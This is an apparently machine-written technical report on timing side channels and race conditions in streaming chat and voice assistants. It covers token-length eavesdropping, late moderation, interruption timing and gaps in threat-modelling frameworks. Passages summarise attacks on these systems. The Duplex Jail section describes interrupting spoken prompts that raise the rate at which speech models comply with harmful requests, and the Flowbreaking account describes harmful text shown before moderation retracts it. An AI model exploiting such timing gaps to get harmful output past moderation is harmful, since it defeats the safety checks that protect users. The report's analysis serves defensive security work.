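# Timing attacks on real-time streaming AI systems

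## How streaming systems work and where timing matters

Chat and voice assistants usually begin to answer before they have finished composing the answer. The underlying language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. A long answer can take many seconds. Streaming hides most of that wait because the server sends the reply in chunks while the model is still generating the rest. Each chunk holds one or more tokens or a short stretch of audio.

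A streamed reply is a series of events, each with a size and a time, and timing attacks exploit this. Someone who cannot read the reply may still learn from those sizes and times. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used them in *Whisper Leak* to identify the topic of encrypted conversations. The order of events also matters, because safety checks, interruptions and actions run alongside the stream. If a check finishes even a moment late, the user may already have read text it should have blocked.

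### A chat reply from request to screen

When a user submits a question, the request goes to a server shared by many customers, where it may wait in a queue until a processor has room. The model then processes the prompt, which includes the question, any earlier conversation and the operator's instructions. This stage is fast relative to the prompt's length because a processor can work on the tokens in parallel, though a long prompt still takes longer than a short one. The model then produces the first token of the reply. The delay between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the reply is called the time to first token. It varies with the load on the server, the length of the prompt and whether the server still has saved computation it can reuse from an earlier request.

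From there the model generates token by token, at an uneven pace, partly because operators use techniques that save time. McDonald and Bar Or mention two of them. In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. In cache sharing, the server reuses work from an earlier prompt, so the reply starts sooner when a prompt resembles a recent one. Both techniques make the speed of the reply depend on what the prompt and the reply contain.

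Two more stages sit between the model and the network. Moderation software may check for harmful content in the prompt before generation starts or in the reply as it grows. Other software packs the tokens into chunks. Some providers send each token immediately, while others send a few together, which makes the text appear in small jumps. The server encrypts and sends each chunk, and the user's browser or app decrypts and displays it.

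A chunk's release point is the last moment when the operator can withhold it. After that, the operator can still delete the words from the display, but the user may have read them. If moderation rejects a chunk after its release point, the time between the release point and the rejection is the exposure window.

### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Nearly all of this traffic travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the "https" in web addresses. TLS hides content well. It does not hide length, and McDonald and Bar Or give the relation in one line:

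$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

Here the plaintext is the chunk before encryption, the ciphertext is what crosses the network, and C is a small constant overhead. A chunk that contains "catastrophe" is therefore eight bytes longer on the network than an otherwise identical chunk that contains "cat", and anyone who can see the packets can measure the difference. By subtracting the constant part, an observer can learn the length of each token if the provider sends one token per chunk, but only the total length if it sends several together.

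This follows from the kind of cipher in use. Some older ciphers worked in fixed blocks, of 16 bytes for example, and rounded every message up to a whole number of blocks, which partly hid its length. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) defines the current version of the standard. By default, it requires compliant applications to support AES-128-GCM and recommends AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305. All three can encrypt a message of any length without rounding it up.

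TLS also doesn't change the number, order or timing of messages. If the server sends two chunks 40 milliseconds apart, they arrive roughly 40 milliseconds apart, with some variation from the network. McDonald and Bar Or point out that none of this is a flaw in the cryptography, since the observer never decrypts anything.

The standard offers a partial remedy by letting a sender add zero bytes to a record (the unit in which TLS encrypts data) so that the record's size no longer reveals the size of its content. Support has lagged, however. In March, Mallawa (2026) noted in *net/tls_sw*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel, that the kernel's own TLS code could not yet add this padding.

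### A spoken turn through a chain of components

Most voice assistants are cascades, in which separate programs detect speech, transcribe it, compose a reply and read the reply aloud. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE2*, describe a working research assistant in enough detail to follow one turn. (Their system also passes information about the speaker's voice from stage to stage, where a plain cascade passes only text.)

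Voice activity detection software first labels incoming sound as speech or silence, here in pieces of 100 milliseconds. Transcription runs at the same time, so most of the text is ready when the speaker stops. The system then decides whether the speaker has finished or is only pausing, a step known as endpointing. In the assistant that Chen and colleagues built, 100 milliseconds of silence triggers this test. The language model predicts what follows the words so far, and the reply begins if a special end-of-turn marker has a probability above 0.3 or is among the 800 most likely continuations. Otherwise, the system waits for more speech.

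Other systems rely more on a fixed or adjustable wait. *Configuring turn detection and interruptions in LiveKit Agents* (Campbell, 2026), a guide to a widely available toolkit for voice agents, gives a typical configuration with a minimum wait of 0.3 seconds after silence and a maximum of 2.5 seconds. A short wait cuts people off when they hesitate, but a long one makes the assistant feel slow. To reduce the delay, LiveKit's toolkit by default has the language model start composing a reply before the software confirms that the user's turn has ended, so the reply may be based on an incomplete sentence. The software cancels the work if the user keeps talking.

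Speech synthesis then turns the reply's text into sound, again in pieces. The synthesiser in Chen and colleagues' system produces 15 units of speech for every 5 tokens it takes in, and 25 units make one second of sound. Five tokens therefore become 0.6 seconds of audio, so playback uses roughly eight tokens per second. A language model on good hardware produces text several times faster than that, and synthesis can usually run faster than playback too. Because the listener needs to hear the words at a normal pace, the surplus audio accumulates in a playback buffer, which stores finished audio until it is played.

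The same gap exists in commercial systems. OpenAI tells developers in its documentation that its server produces audio faster than real time, so when a user interrupts, their device may already have received audio it hasn't played. OpenAI also says that the timer for prompting a silent user starts at the time generation ends plus the duration of the audio, which is consistent with this gap.

Timing is harder to get right when the user speaks over the assistant, which engineers call barge-in. The software must stop the sound, discard the unplayed audio, and correct the record of the conversation, or the model will later refer to things the user never heard. Chen and colleagues handle this by having the user's device request each chunk of audio when it is ready to play it, and by adding words to the record only once the matching audio has gone out.

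OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, a guide to the company's voice interface, explains that the type of connection determines whether the server or the client program tracks how much the user has heard. Over WebRTC or SIP, which are protocols for internet and telephone calls, the server manages the buffer and tracks this amount. Over a WebSocket, a general-purpose two-way connection, the client must track it and report it in milliseconds. A WebSocket also carries everything in sequence on one channel, whereas WebRTC uses separate channels for audio and control events, so a developer using WebRTC cannot assume that a "stop" message and the audio around it will arrive in the order they were sent.

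### Full-duplex models

A single full-duplex model, which listens and speaks at the same time, replaces most of this chain. *DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the conversation into slices of 160 milliseconds. In each slice, the model takes in two short segments of the user's audio, produces four segments of its own speech or silence, and may write up to ten tokens on a separate action channel. That channel carries tool calls, which instruct outside software to do things like play music or set a route, and labels such as "interrupt" and "backchannel" (a brief "mm-hmm" that isn't an attempt to take a turn to speak).

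Zhang and colleagues argue that a cascade's voice detector cannot distinguish the end of a turn from a hesitation, but that a single model processing both sides of the conversation can. The criticism is fair for simple detectors, but a full-duplex model, which listens and speaks at once, can still mistake a pause for the end of a turn. Chen and colleagues report results on Full-Duplex-Bench, a public test of turn-taking, for their own model and Moshi, an early full-duplex model. Moshi started its reply 0.265 seconds after the user finished, while the better version of their model took 1.207 seconds. However, Moshi started talking in 98.5% of the synthetic test cases where the user had only paused, compared with 14.6% for theirs.

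Full-duplex models also take time to write tool calls. Under the limit of ten tokens per slice, a 25-token call takes three slices, or nearly half a second, and any later call waits until that one is complete. The conversation continues in the meantime, so the user may change the request before the call is fully written.

### An illustrative timeline

The table follows one spoken turn through a cascade. The figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the delay before the first sound is realistic for a fast system. Chen and colleagues timed three commercial apps in March 2026, with five trials each, and found average delays of 1.4 seconds for ChatGPT Voice, 2.3 for Grok and 4.0 for Gemini Live.

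| Time (ms, illustrative) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user stops speaking |
| 100 | Voice activity detection reports silence |
| 400 | Endpointing closes the turn |
| 800 | The language model produces its first token |
| 1,100 | The first audio chunk leaves the server |
| 1,150 | The user hears the first sound |
| 2,000 | The language model finishes the text |
| 2,300 | A moderation check on the complete text returns its verdict |
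| 3,100 | The server finishes all 6,000 ms of audio |
| 3,500 | The user starts to speak over the assistant |
| 3,650 | Playback stops |
| 7,150 | Playback would have ended without the interruption |

By the time the moderation verdict arrives, the user has already heard 1,150 milliseconds of speech, which the system cannot retract. When playback stops, the user has heard 2,500 milliseconds of a reply that the server treats as finished. The system should then delete the remaining 3,500 milliseconds from both the buffer and the record. A test that checks only the final transcript would miss both problems.

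### Side channels and race conditions

These pipelines have two kinds of fault. One is a side channel, which is information that a system leaks through its timing or the size of what it sends, rather than through the content. Suppose a clinic's assistant answers a patient's question with only "yes" or "no". After encryption, "yes" is still one byte longer than "no", so anyone who can measure the packet can tell which answer was sent.

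A race condition is a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. Suppose a bank account holds £100 and two requests to withdraw £80 arrive together. If the bank's software completes one withdrawal before checking the balance for the other, it refuses the second request. If it checks the balance for both requests before subtracting anything, it pays out £160. Programmers call this kind of race condition "time of check to time of use" because the balance changes after the software checks it but before the software relies on that check.

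A side channel breaks confidentiality even when, as with the clinic's assistant, the system does everything in the right order and has no bug in the ordinary sense. A race condition breaks a rule about order, and the harm can be just as real when no secret is involved. In testing, a timing leak usually appears as a statistical difference over many requests, because networks add random delay and a single measurement proves little. A single bad run is enough to establish a race condition, though it may take thousands of attempts to produce one.

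### Four attackers

A network observer sees encrypted packets pass but cannot read or change them, so only side channels are useful. For McDonald and Bar Or, the observer could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi as the user. The observer needs no account with the service and leaves no trace on its servers.

A co-tenant is another customer whose requests run on the same server as the victim's. Co-tenants send their own requests and time the replies, without seeing the victim's packets. Where the server reuses stored work, a request that matches part of another customer's recent prompt gets a faster reply. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research that used this timing difference to infer other customers' inputs.

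Ordinary users can also be attackers. They choose what to say and when, and they can interrupt at an awkward moment or open two sessions at once. A user might try to extract part of a harmful answer before moderation blocks it, or to start an action before a slower check can refuse it. Some users also control the client software. A user who runs a WebSocket client on their own machine, for instance, can misreport how much audio has played.

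The third party is not a user but can put sound or data in front of the system. The sound may come from a person across the room or a television, and the data from the owner of a web page that the assistant consults. Campbell notes that a cough or background noise can stop an agent mid-sentence even when no words follow, and a deliberate sound would reach the same detector.

The risk is greater when sound can trigger actions. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, a short remark, such as a request for a song, triggers a tool call while the assistant keeps talking about something else. A single channel carries all incoming sound, whoever made it. A third party that supplies data can also respond slowly, so that the assistant acts on information that was correct when it asked but is now out of date.

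## Why standard threat models miss timing

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and what would stop them. Teams usually start from a published framework or a ranked list of risks, so they can easily miss any risk it leaves out.

These frameworks no longer ignore timing. Since August 2026, the best-known list for language-model applications has included timing and token length among the ways data can leak. The frameworks cover events that happen in the wrong order less well. For example, a moderation verdict that arrives after the user has read the text has no obvious place in that list or in most of the others.

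### OWASP's lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a ranked list of the most serious risks to language-model applications. The last entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers applications that let users run up excessive computation. It mentions side channels twice, both times as a way to steal the model, and neither example concerns what an outsider could learn about a user's conversation. In one, an attacker exploits the input filters to harvest the model's weights and details of its architecture. In the other, the attacker sends information about the model to a machine they control.

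OWASP's fifteen remedies have the same limit. OWASP mentions side channels only under sandboxing, which restricts the model's access to networks and internal services. This doesn't change the size of the packets that the server is supposed to send. Rate limits might slow a co-tenant who times many requests, but they don't affect a network observer, who sends no requests.

A leaked conversation fit more naturally under the second entry, OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, but that entry covered data exposed through the model's output. A reader following it would search the replies for personal data and have no reason to measure packets.

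The disclosure entry in the 2026 edition now includes observable timing and token-length patterns alongside logs, tool calls and retrieved documents, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* also lists log-probabilities (the model's scores for possible tokens) and cache-hit behaviour, which shows whether the server could reuse stored work. McDonald and Bar Or cite papers from 2024 on several of these signals, so the earlier omission was probably partly due to delay in updating the list.

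HackerDNA also describes a timing leak in the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, which concerns software that searches stored documents by similarity. If the software searches every customer's documents before applying the access rules, the response time can reveal that another customer has a matching document, even though the search never returns it.

It is less clear that the new wording would lead anyone to test a streamed reply. Respan advises applying the same classification and redaction rules to these signals as to the reply itself, but delays can't be redacted. HackerDNA's six-step testing guide has the tester measure latency when probing for other customers' documents, but no step involves capturing a reply's packets. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, defines disclosure as exposure through "an unauthorized channel",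 which is broad enough to include packet sizes. However, a tester who works from the examples will look for the typical case it describes, which is personal data that users enter by accident and that later surfaces in other conversations.

HackerDNA describes all ten entries, but none of its descriptions covers a safety check that finishes too late. "Improper output handling" comes closest, since it concerns output that reaches a browser, terminal or database without validation. Output in a moderated stream is validated, but the fault is that the verdict comes after the output has been released.

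OWASP also published a separate list for agentic applications in December 2025. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the older list covers a model that is a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools and with memory between sessions. The agentic list includes a time-of-check fault under identity and privilege abuse, in which an agent continues a workflow after the permission it had at the start has changed or expired. That entry would lead a reviewer to look for outdated permissions, but not for text that reaches the user too early.

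### The other frameworks

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, sorts threats by their effect: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A side channel is a form of information disclosure, but a race condition has no category of its own. A reviewer has to classify it by its result, such as elevation of privilege if it lets someone act without permission. Late moderation is hard to classify even by its result, because when a user reads harmful text that they asked for, nobody has disclosed a secret or gained a privilege in the usual sense.

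LINDDUN, a similar method for privacy, covers side channels better. One of its seven threat types, "detecting", means learning something about a person by observation, without needing to read their data. That fairly describes an observer who infers the topic of an encrypted chat. LINDDUN does not cover moderation failures, because they are not usually privacy harms.

The two main government-backed references on attacks against AI focus on the model and its training data. The 2025 edition of the US standards institute NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST AI 100-2) discusses side channels as one route to model extraction, the theft of a working copy of a model. OWASP was concerned with the same harm in 2025. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry on exfiltration through a model's interface, which covers inferring whether particular data was used in training,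 reconstructing that data, and copying the model. All three techniques assume an attacker who queries the model, which a network observer never does.

The closest descriptions are older and don't concern AI. In the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software faults that MITRE maintains, CWE-208 covers operations whose duration reveals sensitive information. Its parent entry, CWE-203, covers observable differences in general, so it can include differences in packet size. CWE-367 covers time-of-check to time-of-use race conditions.

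In late moderation, however, the software releases text before the check is complete. This is an awkward match for CWE-367 because nothing has to change after the check. CWE-696, "incorrect behavior order", is closer. The distinction affects the repair because checking again just before use fixes a stale result but cannot retract text the user has already read.

The table shows how far each source would guide a reviewer towards two basic checks on a streamed reply. The answers are judgements and assume the reviewer has no prior knowledge of timing attacks.

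| Source | Measure packet sizes and timing? | Confirm that moderation finishes before release? |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Only if the reviewer treats metadata as information | Only if the reviewer thinks to ask about order |
| LINDDUN | Probably, under "detecting" | No |
| OWASP list for language models, 2025 | No | No |
| OWASP list for language models, 2026 | Yes in principle, under disclosure | Not directly |
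| OWASP list for agents | Unlikely | Not directly, though stale permissions are a related case |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| MITRE ATLAS | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| CWE-203 and CWE-208 | Yes | No |
| CWE-367 and CWE-696 | No | Yes, for a reader who finds CWE-696 |

OWASP (2026) announced that the new edition of its AI list maps risks to CWE, NIST's work and ATLAS. Invicti adds that the mappings are in a single appendix covering nine frameworks, whereas the 2025 edition had links under each entry. The appendix suits a compliance team, but a developer who reads only the entry on disclosure may miss the mappings.

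### Explanations with evidence behind them

Safety tests often judge the finished reply, and direct evidence shows that this can hide a problem. In *Duplex Jail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) gave four full-duplex speech models harmful requests and then played a fixed spoken prompt at different moments. They measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that ended in a harmful response according to an automated judge. For PersonaPlex, on a standard set of 520 harmful requests, the rate was 6.5% with no added prompt, 31.2% when the prompt came after the model had finished its reply, and 40.3% when it came one second after the request. A variant of the same model had rates of 9.4%, 37.9% and 48.7% in the same three conditions.

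A tester who waited for the model to finish would have found nearly three-quarters of the increase. On a second set of requests, the early prompt did not consistently beat the alternatives, and one of the other models became less harmful when interrupted, possibly because the interruption cut its speech short. The results suggest that tests at turn boundaries can underestimate the risk for some models. Roh and colleagues also note that some existing benchmarks do test refusals under interruption. Their judge scored the transcript of the whole response, so they could not count how often a refusal turned into compliance partway through.

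Text products have a more basic version of the problem. Evron's *LLM Flowbreaking* describes chat services that displayed several lines of an answer and then replaced them with a refusal or an error message. A test that saved only the final screen would have recorded the moderation as successful.

The research is also fragmented. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews work on what happens when coding agents run commands and use tools. As of July 2026, it covered 39 papers in 17 categories. Only two papers were in the category for time-of-check faults, compared with six for access control and five for isolation, even though the search terms included the abbreviation for time-of-check faults.

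The figure of two understates how much attention faults of this general kind get. Rashidi says that his search was not exhaustive, and he put each paper in only one category even where it fitted several. When he regrouped the categories by underlying defect, one group, "authorization is checked once and trusted forever", included three categories in full, with nine papers between them, and two more in part, with another five. His review was about coding agents, and his search terms did not include side channels, moderation or streaming, so it can't show how much research exists on those topics.

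Rashidi also found no citations between two groups of papers that, he argues, both deal with checking something and acting on it after it may have changed. One group covers files or web pages that change after an agent has checked them. The other covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call outside tools, where the software may check a tool's description once and trust it from then on. The two groups don't share a vocabulary either, though Rashidi argues that a fresh check just before use is a candidate defence for both.

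### Explanations that remain inference

Rashidi's point about researchers may also apply to companies. In a streamed reply, one team may choose the model, another run the servers, a third build the application and a fourth manage the network connection. Each part can meet its own specification while the combination leaks token lengths or releases text too soon. Evron similarly argues that secure design needs both application security and model security. This is a reasonable explanation of how teams miss faults that involve more than one team's work, but it is based on experience and logic rather than on any study of how companies divide the work.

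The diagrams that reviewers draw may also contribute. STRIDE and LINDDUN reviews usually begin with a data-flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system, the data that moves between them and the boundaries where trust changes, but not the order in which data arrives. For a moderated chat service, one arrow runs from the model to the user and another from the model to the moderation software. The diagram is the same whether the verdict arrives two seconds before the text or two seconds after it. It is unclear whether this causes reviewers to miss the fault, since a good reviewer may ask about order anyway, and engineers have long had sequence diagrams that show it.

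Standard threat models may also miss timing because people assume encryption is enough to keep a conversation confidential. AATMF, a less widely used framework for attacks on AI, identifies this assumption about TLS as a mistake in its entry on side channels, which lists response latency, streamed packet sizes and cache timing. This is one framework's diagnosis and doesn't establish how many developers hold the belief. The TLS 1.3 standard contradicts it by warning about traffic analysis in a security appendix.

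At least one AI threat framework, AATMF, covers streaming. To detect attacks, it advises watching for clients that send many similar queries or read a response's metadata without its content. Those signs might expose a co-tenant, but they would not reveal an attacker who only listens to network traffic.

Timing attacks also have few public incident reports. The 2026 OWASP ranking was the first to use incident data, which made up one quarter of the weighting, with a practitioner vote making up the other three quarters. Invicti reports that the data covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A network observer leaves no trace on the victim's servers, so an eavesdropping attack is unlikely to enter such a database, however common it is. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of how common these attacks are, and a ranking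 that gives more weight to incidents will tend to place attacks that leave no trace lower.

OWASP faced a similar problem with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the model reads. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone, but the practitioners' vote kept it first. OWASP attributed the low count to defences that stop attacks before there is an incident to report. A low count for passive eavesdropping would have a different explanation, but in both cases the number of reports is a poor guide to the size of the risk.

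Some ordering faults are publicly recorded under labels that don't mention timing. Rashidi describes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. The official record classifies this flaw as code injection. A second flaw, labeled data exfiltration, allowed a malicious project to extract data, including the user's access keys, before the same kind of confirmation. The essential fault in both was that something happened before the user's decision took effect, but a count of timing faults based on vulnerability labels would miss them.

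### Whether the general categories are enough

Calling these faults side channels and race conditions, as security engineers already do, seems better than creating a new category. STRIDE covers information disclosure, CWE has entries on timing and order, and a competent reviewer can apply them to a stream as well as to anything else. New labels also make checklists longer, and long checklists get less attention. Evron proposed "Flowbreaking" as a third class of attack, beside prompt injection and jailbreaking, and likened it to race conditions, but the specialists he polled could not agree on what to call it. His company sells access controls for language models, so it has an interest in the problem being seen as new.

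General threat-modeling frameworks can usually accommodate a timing fault once someone has found it. They are less help in finding one, because reviewers tend to match each broad category with its usual remedy. A reviewer may mark information disclosure in transit as handled after confirming that the service uses TLS, and harmful output as handled after seeing a moderation filter on the diagram. But in a streaming service, an observer can still learn token lengths despite the encryption, and the filter can reject text that the user has already seen. Reviewers can keep the same categories and catch both faults if the threat model also requires them to ask what the size and timing of each message reveal, and which events must finish before others begin.

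## What a network observer can learn from a streamed reply

An observer who records a streamed reply can measure the size of each encrypted message and the time since the previous one. The observer can feed these measurements directly into a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. To get the examples, the observer sends questions to the same service as an ordinary customer and records the replies. The observer needs the victim's traffic only after the classifier is trained, to get a prediction.

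Recovering someone's exact words is much harder than recognising that a conversation concerns a topic the observer chose in advance. Published success rates for both tasks depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

### Reconstructing the words

In early 2024 many chat services sent each token as soon as it was ready, without disguising its length. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that an observer could read the length of every token from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. For the reply "I need more details about your rash." the lengths are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1, counting the space before each word.

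Many sentences fit any such sequence. Weiss and colleagues give the example of "She has a ___ and a ___", which has at least 795,600 grammatical solutions when the first gap takes a four-letter noun and the second a five-letter noun. To narrow the choice, they fine-tuned a language model on replies from GPT-4 so that it learned the assistant's stock phrases as well as ordinary English. A second model guessed each later sentence, using the guess at the previous one as context.

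On the opening segments of 10,000 test replies, each roughly a reply's first sentence, this method reconstructed 27% almost exactly and inferred the topic of 53%. Both figures assume that the observer has every token length intact. (The March 2024 preprint by Weiss and colleagues gave 29% and 55%, and those figures still circulate.) Openings are the easiest part because assistants tend to begin in the same few ways. Over whole replies, the method got the topic right 38% of the time and came close to the exact wording in 9%.

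The success rate fell further in less favourable conditions. It was 28% for the openings of replies on topics missing from the training data. In traffic captured from ChatGPT's website, it was 38% at quiet times and 36% when the server sometimes grouped tokens together. It was 17.7% for OpenAI's developer interface, which always sent tokens in pairs. When the researchers trained their model on general web text instead of an assistant's replies, the rate was only 5%.

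Weiss and colleagues also used a loose standard for "inferring the topic." They counted a reconstruction as a success if its similarity in meaning to the original exceeded 0.5 on a standard measure. They took that threshold from a survey in which 100 people judged whether reconstructions captured the original's content or topic. In one success just above the threshold, the original sentence was about foods that help with mental focus, but the reconstruction was about foods that help with weight loss and inflammation. An observer would have learned that the user was asking about diet and health, but would have been wrong about the specific health concern.

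Most of the affected companies changed their systems within a month of hearing from the researchers, so these figures describe services as they were in early 2024. Reconstruction may still be possible in other ways, because *NetEcho* (2025) reports recovering both prompts and replies despite the defences services had deployed by then.

### Recognising one topic

McDonald and Bar Or set an easier goal than recovering text. Their classifiers detect only whether a conversation concerns one chosen topic, which in their experiment was the legality of money laundering.

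The researchers had a language model write 100 phrasings of a question on that topic, then sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. As background traffic, they also sent each model 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They added stray spaces to make every request unique, so that cache sharing would not distort the timings. They sent the requests through the providers' APIs from rented cloud machines, where they recorded the packets.

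They trained three kinds of classifier on each model's traffic:

- LightGBM builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It takes all the sizes and gaps as one flat row of numbers.
- An LSTM is a neural network for sequences, which processes the sizes and gaps in order.
- BERT is a language model that its developers trained on ordinary text. McDonald and Bar Or divided the sizes and gaps into 50 ranges each and gave every range its own invented word, so that a reply became a sentence BERT could process.

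In each of five trials, they kept 20 of the 100 phrasings out of training and tested the classifiers on those. They scored the classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores the share of the test set that is on the topic.

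According to the paper's text, scores were above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but its results table shows 13 at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion. Amazon's Nova Lite resisted the attack best, but the strongest classifier still scored 71.2% on it. McDonald and Bar Or give the chance level as 50%, though it was probably nearer 46%, since the test sets seem to have held 2,000 on-topic replies and about 2,343 others.

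The design leaves some doubt about what the classifiers had learned. Many of the 100 phrasings are nearly identical ("Is money laundering illegal?" and "Isn't money laundering illegal?"), so testing on a held-out fifth of them is an easy test. A random sample of Quora questions would also contain few closely related ones, such as whether tax evasion or insider trading is a crime. Replies to those might well have the same shape as replies about money laundering. If so, the classifiers recognise a type of answer rather than the topic, and an observer who used them on real traffic would flag many people who asked other legal questions.

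### Size and timing separately

McDonald and Bar Or also trained each classifier on sizes alone and on gaps alone. In a plain average over the 28 models, the classifiers score about 90% with size alone and between 67% and 71% with timing alone, depending on the classifier. The paper's summary row gives somewhat higher figures, 93% to 97% for size and 70% to 72% for timing, which don't match the averages of its columns. Timing alone is therefore a weak signal for most services, with some exceptions. The table gives LightGBM's scores for six of the 28 models.

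| Model and provider | Size only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 98.6% | 72.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, from Microsoft | 91.5% | 77.2% | 91.3% |
| Mistral Large | 96.0% | 59.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 74.5% | 77.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 65.5% | 65.1% | 65.8% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the timing of messages reveals more than their size. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that Google was sending about 18 tokens in each message, which hides the length of individual words but still lets an observer time each group. Claude 3 Haiku, at about six tokens per message, leaks roughly as much through size as through timing. Combining the two signals adds ten points to the score, so they evidently carry different information. A provider that tests only for token lengths could miss most of the leak from services like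 these.

The gap between the two rows for GPT-4o mini can't come from the model alone. The network, the serving software and the way each company packs its messages all affect the result, so a measurement of a model at one provider is a poor guide to the same model at another. Randomness in the replies seems to matter less. McDonald and Bar Or varied the temperature, which controls how freely a model departs from its most likely wording, and found no statistically significant effect.

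### False alarms when the topic is rare

Nearly half of the replies in the test sets were about money laundering, whereas hardly any would be in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 background conversations for every one about money laundering. They reported that for 17 of the 28 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. For eight models, the projected precision was still 100% when the observer found half of the target conversations.

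These are the most alarming numbers in the paper, and they rest on very few observations. If a classifier finds a share *r* of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share *f* of the background, then at 10,000 to 1

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}$$

Because the multiplier is so large, the projections are reliable only if *f* is measured accurately when it is close to zero. McDonald and Bar Or don't state how many background replies they used for testing, but 2,343, a fifth of 11,716, reproduces several of the projections in their table.

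Suppose a classifier finds half the target conversations and raises one false alarm among the 2,343 background conversations. In a stream of a million background conversations and 100 on the topic, it would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag about 427, for a precision of 10.5%. The table gives the same figure for four models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference between them and the models with a perfect score is a single false alarm.

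A count of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. By the statistical rule of three, if an event never occurs in *n* independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 2,343 questions, that is 0.13%, or 1,280 false alarms per million. At that rate and 20% recall, the observer would find 20 target conversations among 1,300 flagged ones, a precision of about 1.5%. The five trials used different random splits, so together they may have covered more of the background. Even if they covered all 11,716 questions without a false alarm, the same calculation gives a precision of about 7%.

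The results for the 17 models are consistent with any precision from 1.5% to 100% at 20% recall. Showing that at least half the flagged conversations were correctly flagged would have required about 150,000 background replies with no false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge the problem in general terms, writing that the projections extrapolate from the test set, that real performance depends on actual traffic, and that "conservative interpretation is warranted". The abstract gives the 100% figure without that caveat.

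The ratio of 10,000 to 1 is an assumption that suits only an observer searching everybody's traffic. An observer with a short list of suspects has much better odds. The next table applies the formula to both cases.

| False alarms among 2,343 background replies | 10,000 to 1, 20% recall | 10,000 to 1, 50% recall | 100 to 1, 20% recall | 100 to 1, 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, taken at face value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
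| One | 4.5% | 10.5% | 82% | 92% |
| None, at the limit of the rule of three | 1.5% | 3.8% | 61% | 80% |

At 100 to 1, even the precision in the pessimistic row is high enough to justify a closer look at someone. McDonald and Bar Or name oppressive governments as the main danger, and a government that already watches particular journalists or activists is closer to the right-hand columns than the left. It may also be willing to act on weak evidence. A precision of 10% would be useless in court, but it would reduce a million conversations to a few hundred, and most of the people on that list would have been flagged wrongly.

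McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound on what an adversary could do. Their best evidence comes from a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, in which all three classifiers kept improving as the training data grew, BERT most of all. They also expect an observer to do better with longer conversations, with better classifiers and by watching the same user several times.

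More data and better classifiers would probably help, but calling the reported results a lower bound is too strong. McDonald and Bar Or say that varied traffic and network noise could make the attack work less well outside the laboratory, and they tested only single questions sent from cloud machines. The gain from watching one user repeatedly may also be smaller than it looks. A law student who triggers one false alarm is likely to ask similar questions the next week and trigger another, so a second flag on the same person is much less convincing than it would be if false alarms were independent.

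The measurements are good evidence that unprotected streams reveal topics. But they all predate the changes that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI made between August and October 2025, so they don't show how exposed a given service is today.

### Identifying the model and the kind of question

The newest large study covers more kinds of inference but is further removed from commercial services. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges by sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models. The prompts fall into six categories, such as summarisation, code generation and mathematical reasoning. They also recorded runs of AI agents working in teams on shared tasks, numbering 2,838 according to the abstract and 3,970 according to the method description.

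In the paper's headline figures, the classifier identifies the model with 97.7% accuracy, the category of prompt with 76.7% and a team's task with up to 90.7%. The detailed results are lower, at 95.7%, 67.4% and about 86% respectively, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Guessing would score 10%, 16.7% and 10%, so the leak is large on either set of numbers.

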